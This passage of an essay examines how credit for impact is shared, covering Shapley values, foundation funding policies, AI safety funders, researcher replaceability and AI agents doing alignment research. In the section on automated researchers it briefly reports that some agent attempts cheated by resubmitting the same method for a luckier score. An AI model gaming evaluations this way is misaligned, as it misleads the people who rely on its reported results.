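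Other targets could be just as fair as the midpoint. One reader suggested weighting the two outcomes by the money behind them, $3.3 million from GiveWell and $1 million from the donor, which gives a target of about $6.5 million. Another reader thought that people with similar values should pool what they know, have one of them fund the shared favourite, and choose the next-best charity together. This is the single-agent approach again, and it seems best for donors who disagree mainly about facts, whereas GiveWell's donor disagreed about values.

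### Trading certificates

Sempere proposed a different solution in 2020, using certificates of impact. A certificate is a sellable claim to the credit for some good that has been done. He rounds the two maximums to $6 million and $8 million, and assumes that money beyond $6 million would, in GiveWell's view, do more good at GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. He also assumes that the donor would have achieved nothing without GiveWell's research. GiveWell and the donor therefore get equal Shapley credit for every dollar the donor gives.

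The donor gives a first dollar to the worm charity and gets half the credit. They could then give the charity a second dollar, or use that dollar to buy GiveWell's half of the credit for the first. Because returns are diminishing, the first dollar did slightly more good than a second would, so the donor buys GiveWell's half. GiveWell sends the money it receives to GiveDirectly. The donor's third dollar goes to the worm charity, the fourth buys GiveWell's credit for the third, and so on. At the end, the worm charity has received $500,000 from the donor, GiveDirectly has received $500,000, and each side holds all the credit for the gift it preferred.

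So the trade leads to the same split that GiveWell chose. The split depends on what each side could have achieved alone, because in the two-player formula each side keeps that amount and gets half of $s$. A donor who had a good use for the money without GiveWell's help would therefore be entitled to more, and Sempere thinks GiveWell's midpoint is harsh on such a donor. To apply the formula, GiveWell would have to know what the donor would otherwise have done, and the donor would have a reason to exaggerate how good that alternative was.

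The result depends less on the Shapley value than it appears to. Sempere says it is very similar if the two sides trade counterfactual impact instead. He also sets the price of each certificate at one dollar, although he notes that the donor would pay more and GiveWell would accept less. A different price would give a different split. GiveWell and the donor also value the two charities differently, so Sempere cannot put their gains on one scale. Giving each a half share is therefore an assumption about bargaining.

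### Funging, matching and splitting

GiveWell could talk to a donor with $1 million, but it couldn't negotiate with thousands of small donors. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares three policies for a large foundation in the same position.

| Policy | Good Ventures' response when an individual gives $1 more | Change in the charity's income |
|---|---|---|
| Funging: fill whatever gap is left | Gives $1 less | $0 |
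| Splitting: give a fixed fair share | No change | $1 |
| Matching: give $1 for every $1 | Gives $1 more | $2 |

Funging fills every funding gap but gives individuals little reason to donate. Matching gives them a strong reason, but lets them decide how much Good Ventures spends and where. It also produces the same double counting as leverage. If an individual gives $1 and Good Ventures matches it with $1 that it would not otherwise have given, the individual can claim credit for $2 and Good Ventures for $1, although the charity received only $2. Their Shapley values are $1.50 and $0.50.

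GiveWell chose splitting. It recommended that Good Ventures pay for either all the most important gaps ($24.9 million) or half the cost of a longer list of good ones (about $44.4 million), whichever was more. It picked half largely because basing the figure on a forecast of other people's donations would have amounted to funging. In a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2016) wrote up, the economist S. Nageeb Ali said he had not seen the strategy before but thought it defensible, since it solves the coordination problem without anyone having to talk to each donor.

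Splitting works less well over several years. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium points out that an unfilled gap can carry over to the next year. Suppose that it carries over completely and Good Ventures pays half of what remains each year. An extra dollar from an individual reduces next year's gap by a dollar, so Good Ventures gives 50 cents less that year and 25 cents less the year after. After three years it has withheld 87.5 cents, and in the long run it withholds nearly the whole dollar. The donor's dollar has mostly replaced money that Good Ventures would have given later, though the donor thinks that it added to the charity's income.

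In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman objects instead that the policy is needlessly adversarial, because it guards against donors withdrawing when none have yet done so. He also thinks it takes too little account of how much larger Good Ventures is than the other donors.

How much this matters depends on what Good Ventures would do with the money it saves. In 2015 GiveWell's benchmark for that money was direct cash transfers, and by its 2016 estimates its other top charities did three to seven times as much good. On those figures, a fully displaced gift to one of those charities achieved between a seventh and a third of what the donor expected. But by 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and then led Open Philanthropy, had changed his mind about the value of the saved money. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) imagined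 four ways the foundation might later find something five times as good as the top charities, each with an independent 10% chance. The chance that at least one would happen is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, so a saved dollar would be worth at least 1.7 times as much, in expectation, as one given immediately. He called this view very tentative and unstable. If he was right, a donor whose gift was displaced did more good in expectation than one whose gift wasn't.

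GiveWell and Good Ventures dropped the splitting formula in 2016, and Good Ventures began giving from a budget based on its own priorities. Karnofsky still didn't want Good Ventures to get a reputation for closing every funding gap, because he thought other donors would then avoid the causes it liked. His concern is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how many donors would do so.

### The funders of AI safety research

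The same foundation, under another name, is now the largest funder of AI safety research. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, and Tuna and Moskovitz still provide most of its money. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which a grantmaking platform keeps up to date, lists thirteen funders as of 1 November 2026. These are the nine largest, with totals that Manifund describes as often best guesses:

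| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million |
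| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

All thirteen add up to about $1.85 billion for 2026, and Coefficient Giving accounts for 54% of that. Both figures are probably too high, because Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. Manifund also warns that some money may be counted twice, for example when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, which then makes grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 total also includes other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the AI part at about $29 million of $34.33 million.

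The list also makes the funders look more independent than they are. Moskovitz is paying $29.03 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn is paying the other $34.10 million. Both are also funding the first round of Lightcone Commons. If a group loses its grant from one of these sources and applies to another, it may be asking the same person for money.

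Many groups have several of these funders. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, announced more than $30 million of commitments from 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and named Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters. Redwood Research depends much more on one funder. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, while Manifund lists a grant of more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient Giving can plausibly say that much of Redwood's work wouldn't exist without its funding. For FAR.AI, each funder's claim depends on whether the others would have made up the difference.

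Sempere's 2019 essay contains a model that fits this field fairly well. One large foundation can pay for 250 projects, and ten small ones can pay for 20 each, so the large one has 56% of the money. There are 500 possible projects, which all cost the same, and the $k$-th best is worth $0.99^k$. If each coalition of foundations funds the best projects it can afford, all eleven together produce a total value of 97.9. Without the large foundation, the small ones would fund the best 200 projects and produce 85.7. The large foundation's counterfactual impact is the difference, 12.2, or 12% of the total.

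Its Shapley value is higher. It is equally likely to arrive after any number $m$ of small foundations from zero to ten, and it then adds $91.0 \times 0.99^{20m}$. The average is 40.4, or 41% of the total. (Sempere reports 7.7, which doesn't seem to follow from these assumptions.)

The 12% figure is based on the assumption that the small foundations would switch to the best projects if the large one left. If instead the large foundation funds the best 250 projects, and the small ones would keep funding the next 200 even if it left, its departure would reduce the total by 91.0, or 93%. So the same foundation, with the same budget, could be responsible for 12% or 93% of what the field achieves, depending on how other funders would react.

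### What the funders publish

The funders publish much more about how much they give than about how they react to each other. Coefficient Giving has a public database of grants, though Manifund found that it leaves out some large ones, including the Redwood grant and a $160 million grant to the organisation Resolution. The database would be more useful if it also listed each group's total budget and each funder's share of it. Karnofsky's 2016 argument against closing every funding gap was about global health charities, and it may apply less to AI safety, which has fewer small donors to discourage. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) notes that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders have all been in the field for a long time, and that public attention to AI hasn't yet brought in many new ones. If so, most of the money that one funder attracts to a project would otherwise have gone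 to another safety project, so the funder's leverage is small.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund comes closest to building displacement into its decisions. Its S-process asks a set of recommenders how valuable further money would be to each applicant at each level of funding, and software turns their answers into grants. Because the value of the next dollar falls as a group's grant grows, recommenders who like the same group don't fill its funding gap twice. This deals with funging inside a round, but each recommender must still judge what funders outside the round will do, and they don't have much time to do so. Zvi (2025), who has been a recommender three times, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he could not seriously investigate all the promising applications even though he spent well over the required hours.

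Problems with the fund's 2026 process could provide better evidence. The organisers said these problems stopped some applications that their evaluators had recommended. Instead of guessing at $p$ for these cases, someone could ask the groups a year later whether they found the money elsewhere or shrank. Their answers would help show how easy the fund is to replace.

The Long-Term Future Fund gave small grants, typically between $10,000 and $150,000, to individuals and new projects. In 2023 its managers described the kinds of grant they would make at several budget sizes. This shows donors what the next dollar would buy, which can be much less valuable than what the average dollar bought. The fund closed in August 2026 and is passing most of its remaining money to Lightcone Commons. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, hadn't published any grants by November.

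Lightcone Commons and Tallinn have publicly made some funding conditional on what others give. When Lightcone Commons launched, Tallinn's $10 million depended on other funders contributing $10 million. He has also offered at least $5 million for a prize for inspections between AI labs, plus up to $5 million more at a rate of $1 for every $2 that others give. Other funders can see from such an offer exactly how much money theirs will attract, but not where Tallinn's money would otherwise have gone. If it would have gone to equally good safety work, their leverage is zero. Lightcone Commons also discourages funders from waiting for each other by giving certain people budgets for immediate grants. It repays them from the first money that the next round allocates to the same project, so funding a project early costs them little.

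Some funders avoid competing over grants by pooling their money. Astralis Foundation, working with Macroscopic, expects to give out around $10 million through its call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project, one of the largest pools for independent safety research. OpenAI's contribution of $7.5 million in February 2026 brought the project's total to more than £27 million ($34 million), according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, but Manifund found no published list of what each gave.

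OpenAI said its money would increase the number of vetted projects the institute could support. At £50,000 to £1 million per project, it would pay for between six and 120 of them. The claim is true if the other backers and the British government would have given the same amount anyway, but OpenAI offered no evidence that they would.

Even if OpenAI is right, its counterfactual impact is probably smaller than its 22% share of the money suggests, because a pool should fund the best projects first. Suppose a pool with two equal funders can pay for two projects, one worth 10 and one worth 6. If either funder left, the pool would drop the weaker project, so each has a counterfactual impact of 6. Their Shapley values are 8 each. An annual report that divided the pool's achievements in proportion to contributions would also credit each with 8, which would overstate what another contribution of that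 size could achieve.

All these estimates assume that one funder leaves and the others stay, which may be the wrong comparison. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the value of the leading AI companies fell by 80%, and suspects that Tallinn, Moskovitz, the OpenAI Foundation and donors who work at the labs are all heavily exposed to AI. Several funders might then cut their grants at the same time. The group's counterfactual impact would be very large, even if each funder's was modest because the others could replace it. One commenter on Chen's questions thought this might be fine, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled.

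### How development banks share the credit

Development banks have dealt with double counting for longer. They lend to projects in poorer countries partly to bring in private investors, and they report how much private finance they have "mobilised". If three banks lend to one power station and each reports all the private money in it, their combined total is three times the real amount.

The World Bank and the other large multilateral banks have agreed on a joint method to prevent this. A bank that directly arranged some private finance, for example under a contract to find lenders, reports that amount. The banks divide the rest of the private money in proportion to their own lending. Suppose one bank lends $60 million to the power station, another lends $20 million, and private investors put in $100 million that neither bank arranged. The first bank reports $75 million and the second reports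 $25 million.

If both loans were necessary to attract the investors, each bank would have a counterfactual impact of $100 million of private finance. If the two banks are the players, each would have a Shapley value of $50 million. The pro-rata shares of $75 million and $25 million also follow from Shapley values if every dollar lent is a separate player and all the dollars are interchangeable, because each dollar then gets an equal share. Sempere treated dollars this way in his informal proof. This works better for money than for people, because one dollar can replace another.

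The pro-rata rule needs only the banks' accounts, and the shares always add up to the total. But it assumes that the banks attracted all the private money. Even if investors would have put in $70 million without the banks, the two banks would still report $100 million. The rule also gives investors no share, so if they reported what their money achieved, the double counting would return.

A grantee's funders could use the same pro-rata rule in their annual reports. Tallinn would claim 54% of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round achieved, and Moskovitz 46%. In the example of two funders and two labs where both funders were needed, the funders' combined share was 76.7. If one paid three quarters of the grant, a pro-rata split would give it 57.5 and the other 19.2, while the Shapley value gives each 38.3. The pro-rata rule would be easy to apply to FAR.AI, which knows how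 much it received from each funder. It would also be much harder to abuse than counterfactual claims.

Credit for a pooled fund is harder to divide because somebody has to run the fund. When several lenders make a loan together, the OECD credits half of the private finance to whoever arranged the loan and divides the other half among all the official lenders in proportion to what they lent. If the Alignment Project's backers adopted that rule, the UK AI Security Institute would get half of the credit because it finds and chooses the projects, plus a share for any money it put in. OpenAI, which provided 22% of the money, would get 11% of the credit. The one-half share is a convention, and to check it, someone would have to estimate what the backers would have achieved if each had chosen its own projects.

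## Researchers who could have been replaced

A grant's impact depends on whether another funder would have stepped in, and a researcher's impact in a job depends on who would have been hired instead. If the next-best applicant would have done the work nearly as well, the researcher adds only the small difference between their work and the other applicant's, plus whatever the displaced applicant then does elsewhere. Effective altruists call this the replaceability argument, which applies counterfactual impact to careers.

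### The argument and its revision

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) gave the argument its standard academic form. In its example, Sophie, a graduate, can work for a charity as a doctor in a poor country, or she can earn $150,000 a year and donate two thirds of it. At the charity she would save ten lives a week. But charity jobs are competitive, so if she turns this one down, someone slightly less efficient will take it and save nine. By taking the job, she would therefore save only one additional life a week. Her donations would be almost entirely additional, because whoever took the high-paying job in her place would probably give away very little.

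MacAskill guessed that a typical graduate would make 40 times as much difference by earning and donating as by doing charity work. Only a factor of two comes from replaceability, because he assumed that half the benefit of the charity work would happen anyway. The remaining factor of 20 comes from assuming that the donations would pay for two charity workers, at a charity ten times as cost-effective. Even if Sophie were irreplaceable, his figures would still favour the lucrative career by 20 to 1.

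He also applied the argument to harmful work. If Sophie refuses a job as a petrochemical engineer, someone else will take it and the company will probably emit as much carbon dioxide as before. She therefore harms nobody by taking the job, and her donations do some good. MacAskill did not extend the argument to careers he called reprehensible, such as working as a hit man.

80,000 Hours popularised the argument in its early years and then partly retracted it. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) admits that the organisation had sometimes suggested that the direct impact of taking a job is typically close to zero, and had used this as a partial defence of harmful jobs. It gives three reasons why the effect may be far from zero:

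- The employer may find nobody else suitable at the same salary, and leave the post empty.
- The person who gets the offer is the top candidate, and employers often report that the next best is much worse.
- The displaced applicant is free to do useful work somewhere else.

The argument shows that your impact is smaller than it looks, but not by how much. Half of a large benefit or harm is still large. 80,000 Hours adds that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do it anyway. MacAskill had conceded in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex than his example, but he left out the complications because they didn't affect his philosophical point. They do affect the size of your impact, which someone choosing a job needs to know.

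The organisation apologised because it feared that the simple version had put people off high-impact jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours. At least one reader had reacted this way. Rieber (2015), in *The bittersweetness of replaceability*, describes planning to save lives as an infectious disease researcher, then concluding that this would be futile because she would only displace applicants who were roughly as good. Her conclusion follows only if the applicants she displaced would have done nothing useful instead.

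### Following the displaced applicants

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, criticised the Simple Analysis in his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012). This was his term for comparing a person only with their immediate replacement. He argued that hiring one person sets off a chain of further replacements, and he proposed adding up the effect of every step.

Suppose three labs each have one post, and you are the best applicant for the post at lab 1. If you apply, everyone behind you moves down one place.

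| Post | Without you | With you | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 | Ben, 90 | You, 100 | 10 |
| Lab 2 | Carla, 60 | Ben, 70 | 10 |
| Lab 3 | Dev, 45 | Carla, 50 | 5 |
| Total | 195 | 220 | 25 |

The Simple Analysis counts only the first row and credits you with 10. The whole chain is worth 25 if Dev, who no longer has a post, does nothing else of value, and 40 if he does independent research worth 15.

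How the chain ends matters more than any of the gaps along it. If Dev wasn't in the field, lab 3 would have found nobody without you, so you add 70 by raising the total from 150 to 220. If Ben is so discouraged that he leaves research, Carla and Dev keep their posts and you add 10. If Ben instead takes a job that does 30 units of harm, the world is 20 units worse off because you applied.

You also have to subtract the value of what you would have done otherwise. If that was independent work worth 40, taking the job is better when the chain is worth 70 but worse when it is worth 25. An applicant therefore mainly needs to know whether the field is short of people or short of posts. If there are empty posts, each new researcher eventually fills one, however many people compete for the particular job they take, but if there are too few posts, someone at the end of the chain is left without one.

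The post at lab 1 might also have stayed empty. If there is a 30% chance that the lab would reject Ben and hire nobody, your expected impact is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 25 = 47.5, nearly five times the figure from the Simple Analysis. You can get some idea of that chance by asking the employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you, as 80,000 Hours suggests. It also recommends giving more weight to things that are easier to judge, such as whether the organisation does valuable work and whether you are a good fit for it.

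### One post and several equal applicants

Sempere uses hiring to show how Shapley values divide credit. An organisation has one post, and whoever fills it will produce 100. There are $n$ equally good applicants, who would all otherwise be idle. This is the same game as Shapley's market in gloves, with the organisation holding the left glove. If there are at least two applicants, each has a counterfactual impact of zero and the organisation has a counterfactual impact of 100.

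In the Shapley calculation, the organisation adds 100 unless it arrives before every applicant, which happens in one out of every $n+1$ orders. An applicant adds 100 only by arriving second, straight after the organisation, which has probability $\frac{1}{n+1} \times \frac{1}{n}$. The shares of the total are therefore

$$\phi_{\text{org}} = \frac{n}{n+1}, \qquad \phi_{\text{applicant}} = \frac{1}{n(n+1)}.$$

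| Applicants | Organisation | Each applicant | All applicants together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 75 | 8.3 | 25 |
| 7 | 87.5 | 1.79 | 12.5 |

Sempere gives 85.71 and 2.38 for seven applicants, but those are the figures for six. He also guessed, without proof, that the organisation's share is $(n-1)/n$. That is right if $n$ counts the organisation as well as the applicants, so he probably included the organisation in the seven.

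Sempere concludes that a lot of the impact goes to whoever created the post. Both measures support this when good people are idle. But several parties may have created the post together. If it needs both a funder and a supervisor, and seven people apply, an applicant adds value only when the funder and supervisor both arrive before any applicant. That happens in one of every 36 possible orders, so out of 100, the applicants share 2.8 between them and the funder and supervisor get 48.6 each.

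This result depends heavily on the assumption that the applicants would otherwise be idle. If each of the seven would otherwise do research worth 60, filling the post adds only 40 to the total. The organisation's counterfactual impact falls to 40 and its Shapley value to 35. Creating a post in a field where all the good researchers are already busy mostly moves people from one job to another.

Bare shares can mislead an applicant in both directions, as they can mislead a funder. Suppose you are the only person who could do the job, and you have other work worth 60. Your Shapley share is 50, so if you compared the two numbers, you would choose the other work, and the world would lose 40. Now suppose there are two applicants, and you have other work worth 10 while your rival has none. If you ignored your other work when looking up your share in the table, you would find 16.7 and take the job.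 Your rival would then be idle, and the world would lose the 10 you could have produced elsewhere.

The table uses option-based values, which are as odd a measure of credit here as they were for the rescue missions. The successful applicant does all the work but gets 1.79, the same as each of the six people the organisation rejected. With action-based values, the organisation and the person it hired get 50 each, no matter how many people applied.

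Real applicants are rarely equal. If you would produce 100 and each of the other six would produce 90, the game splits into 90 that the organisation can get from any of the seven and 10 that it can get only from you. Your share is 90/56 from the first part plus 5 from the second, or 6.6. Each rival gets 1.6 and the organisation gets 83.75. Your counterfactual impact is 10, before counting what the person you displace does instead.

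### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Nobody can observe the same lab both with and without a particular researcher, so the closest thing to an experiment is a researcher's sudden death. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) started from 10,349 elite American life scientists and found 112 who had died suddenly and unexpectedly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They excluded 136 others whose deaths could have been anticipated by colleagues, who might have adjusted beforehand.

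They then followed 5,267 coauthors of the 112, about 47 each, and counted their publications, weighting each by how often its journal is cited. Nearly every coauthor had a matched control, a scientist of similar career age and output whose own eminent collaborator had not died. Comparing the two groups before and after the death removes changes that would have happened anyway, such as the usual decline in output with age.

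The coauthors' output fell by 8.2% relative to the controls. The fall became statistically significant three to four years after the death and showed no sign of recovery. If each of the 47 coauthors lost 8.2%, their combined loss would equal the entire output of nearly four coauthors, in addition to the work the star would have done.

The loss of a teammate explains only part of the fall in output. The fall was smaller but still significant when the researchers left out papers written with the star, and on average the coauthors had not published with the star for nine years. Output fell more among coauthors who worked on closely related topics. It did not fall significantly more among coauthors of stars with ties to the committees that award government grants, although one would expect it to if the main loss were access to money. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the star was an irreplaceable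 source of ideas.

A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), complicates this by looking at whole subfields after the early death of an eminent life scientist. Collaborators again published less in the subfield, but people who had never worked with the scientist published markedly more, by 8.6% in the working-paper version, which covers 452 deaths. Their papers were also disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the leader of a field while the leader was alive.

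So outsiders did replace the star, but they brought different ideas. This fits neither MacAskill's picture of a substitute who does the same work slightly less well nor the picture of a gap that nobody fills. The star's counterfactual impact would have to include the collaborators' extra papers and subtract the papers outsiders would have written without the star. Counts of articles and citations are too crude to show which group of papers is worth more.

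These studies provide little evidence about ordinary hiring. The stars were roughly the top 5% of their profession and had spent decades building up knowledge and collaborators. A lab loses much less when it hires its second-choice candidate than when its director dies. The results are more relevant to a senior researcher considering leaving a field than to a graduate deciding whether to enter it.

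### What trainees would have done otherwise

For people joining AI safety research, the main evidence comes from training programmes. MATS, one of the largest, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for a few months. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, report on a cohort of 63, whom the programme asked what they would most likely have been doing that winter if it hadn't existed. The most common answers were:

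| Alternative | Share of scholars |
|---|---|
| Independent alignment research without a mentor | 24% |
| A job at a technology company, not on alignment | 21% |
| Independent alignment research with a mentor | 13% |
| Taking classes | 13% |

Perhaps a third of the participants would have been doing alignment research anyway, and for them the programme added whatever difference mentoring and company made. It may have added a researcher for each of the fifth who would otherwise have had ordinary technology jobs. It also took time away from mentors' other work, as 74% of them said they would otherwise have spent that time on the same projects they pursued outside the programme.

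None of this shows what an individual scholar added by accepting a place. The programme accepted 15% of its 429 applicants, and Rocket and colleagues describe the applicants who narrowly missed out as generally quite talented. Had one scholar declined, a similar person would probably have come instead. The programme can therefore make a large difference even though each scholar makes only a small one by taking a place. This is the hiring game again, with the programme as the organisation. The number of places depended on money as well as mentors, and MATS was able to accept about 18 more people by cutting the stipend from $40 an hour to $30. MATS says that by 2026 it had about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places.

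The survey answers are weak evidence even about the programme. Respondents had to guess what they would otherwise have done, and one scholar who named a job at an AI lab as the alternative added that it might not have been realistic. The question also covered only one winter. Someone who would have spent it writing ordinary software might have moved into alignment the following year, in which case the programme only made the move happen sooner. In an earlier survey, 35% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend, and people that keen might well have found another way into alignment.

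MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025. It warns that the 123 who replied were disproportionately engaged and successful, so it treats their answers as an upper bound on its impact. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger CV or a reference may mainly help one person get a job ahead of another. In that case, the gain depends on whether employers end up with better matches.

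A comparison with rejected applicants would be better. In 2026 each mentor's group ranked its applicants, made offers to the top of the list and put others on a waiting list, so MATS could check where the last people to get in and the first to miss out were working 18 months later. That would show whether the programme helped its participants, but it could overstate what the field gained. If a participant and a near-miss compete for the same job, and the participant gets it because of the programme, the comparison shows one extra researcher when there is none. To find out whether the field gained a researcher, someone would have to ask employers whom they would otherwise have hired.

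### AI agents as the next-best applicant

The replacement could be an AI system. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of AI agents try to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents, each running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways of training a small model, and tried each one in about 30 minutes on a single processor. A separate program scored the results on three to five public benchmarks. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed, and methods that damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

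The agents' best methods improved results on all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents never saw, and kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours.

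Chen and colleagues write that they "do not treat this as a direct comparison", because the researchers could not test an idea and improve it. The agents' figure is also inflated because it is the highest of about 150 noisy scores, whereas the researchers proposed about four ideas per failure. The researchers may not have been the strongest in the field either. Anthropic says in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while six researchers' methods closed 20% on average. It also says that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, which is the fairer comparison.

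The result still matters for replaceability because agents cost less than researchers. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and the study paid its researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, not counting processors or the work of setting up the benchmarks, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. Someone who plans to spend a career proposing training methods for failures that already have good benchmarks can therefore expect a cheaper substitute, and their counterfactual impact may be close to zero. The study also gives some evidence that the choice of direction is replaceable here, since thirty runs that began from a human idea did about as well as thirty that didn't.

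That doesn't make the earlier human work replaceable. Every run began with a survey of published methods, and 98% of the agents' proposals on flattery built on one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in a single test run, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. The agents also needed somebody to define each failure and build tests for it. If the tests are essential and a researcher and a team of agents could find equally good methods, the shares are the same as for an organisation with two applicants. The people who built the tests get 66.7 instead of 50, and the researcher gets 16.7.

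The study covers only problems with a score, so it leaves out failures nobody has measured yet, research whose results are hard to check, and harms that appear only over days of work. Even on scored problems, 39 of 1,601 attempts involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier result. In a further test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, against 72% for the released model. The results are close, but the agent was optimising for the same ten failures that the test measured, while the released model's training had wider aims.

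How much the agents add then depends on the researchers they displace, as it did with Ben and Carla. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier experiment of the same kind, that alignment has far more promising directions than people to work on them. If so, a researcher whose task an agent takes over can move to one of those directions, and the field gains nearly a whole researcher's work for a few hundred dollars. But the researcher can move only if someone will pay for the new project and the researcher has the skills for it. MATS turns away applicants for lack of money and mentors, which suggests that many junior researchers would have trouble finding both.

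## Deciding who counts as a contributor and what each group is worth

Every share so far depends on the choice of players. In the hiring example, counting a supervisor as a player cut the seven applicants' combined share from 12.5 to 2.8. Sempere ran into the same problem with his vaccination example. The reminder charity's half share of the extra 500,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each, assumed that the state was a single player.

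But a state is made up of ministries, departments and agencies. Sempere supposes that ten of them are necessary and that each spends $6 million. The charity then shares credit for the extra vaccinations with ten bodies instead of one, and its cost per extra vaccination rises to $2.20.

| Players in the state | Charity's share | Charity's cost per vaccination | State's combined share | State's cost per vaccination |
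|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250,000 | $0.40 | 3,250,000 | $18.46 |
| 10 | 45,455 | $2.20 | 3,454,545 | $17.37 |
| 85 | 5,814 | $17.20 | 3,494,186 | $17.17 |

Sempere had expected the charity to look worse than a government agency, and was surprised that it seemed cheaper however he grouped the state. But in the last row, with 85 necessary bodies, the charity looks slightly more expensive than the state, even though spending and vaccinations are unchanged.

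The charity's counterfactual impact stays at 500,000 vaccinations, or $0.20 each, in every row, because the calculation removes only the charity. Grouping does matter for the state. As one body, it has a counterfactual cost of $17.14 per vaccination, but if it is split into ten agencies, each can claim all 3.5 million vaccinations for its $6 million, or $1.71 per vaccination. So a contributor's counterfactual impact depends on how one draws the boundary around that contributor, and its Shapley value also depends on the boundaries around everyone else.

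### Splitting and merging

In his 2020 essay, Sempere says he would like a measure of credit to have a property he calls the "irrelevance of cabals". If several contributors combine into one, the new contributor should get the sum of their previous credit. Shapley values don't have this property. Suppose that one charity pulls 30 puppies out of a pond and another dries them, and that the puppies need both. Each charity gets credit for 15 puppies. If the second charity's towel department becomes a separate organisation, and the puppies need all three organisations, each gets credit for 10. The two parts of the second charity then get 20 in total for the same work, instead of 15.

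Sempere says that Shapley values reward splitting, but they can also reward merging. In the example of the funder and two labs, the labs got 30 and 10. If the labs merge, the funder and the merged lab are both necessary and get 50 each, so the labs' combined share rises from 40 to 50.

This happens because Shapley values split each joint piece of value equally among the players involved. The 30 puppies are one positive piece, so a charity that becomes two players gets two shares of it. The funder's game included a piece of −60 for all three players, which corrected for the overlap between the labs. When two of the three merge, this loss is split between two players instead of three, so the one left out bears 30 instead of 20. Any two of them therefore gain 10 by merging, at the third's expense. If the funder merged with lab A, lab B's share would drop from 10 to zero.

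Sempere suggests that the Banzhaf power index avoids the problem when the outcome is all or nothing, as in a vote. The index averages what a player adds to each possible coalition of the other players, with equal weight on each coalition. Three contributors who are all necessary to a result worth 100 get 25 each. If two of them merge, they get 50, the same as their combined credit before, and the index handles other mergers of two players equally well. But the three original shares add up to only 75, so the index gives up efficiency, and if all three merge they get 100, so it still fails for larger groups.

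### Parents, chip makers and the apple

It is also unclear where the list of contributors should stop. In a puzzle by Ozzie Gooen that appears in Sempere's essay, Emma sees 50 puppies drowning. She can save 30 alone, but she calls over Phil and together they save all 50. If only the two of them count as players, Emma's Shapley value is 40 puppies and Phil's is 10. Gooen jokes that each should really get an infinitesimal fraction of the puppies, because neither would exist without their parents, and the parents had parents too. A research result likewise needed the researchers' parents and teachers, and the companies that made the chips.

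This regress is a problem because it doesn't shrink every share in proportion. Suppose the funder and the two labs also need a chip maker. This is the same game as the one with two necessary funders, so the funder and the chip maker get 38.3 each, lab A gets 18.3 and lab B gets 5. Lab A now has 3.7 times lab B's credit, up from three times without the chip maker.

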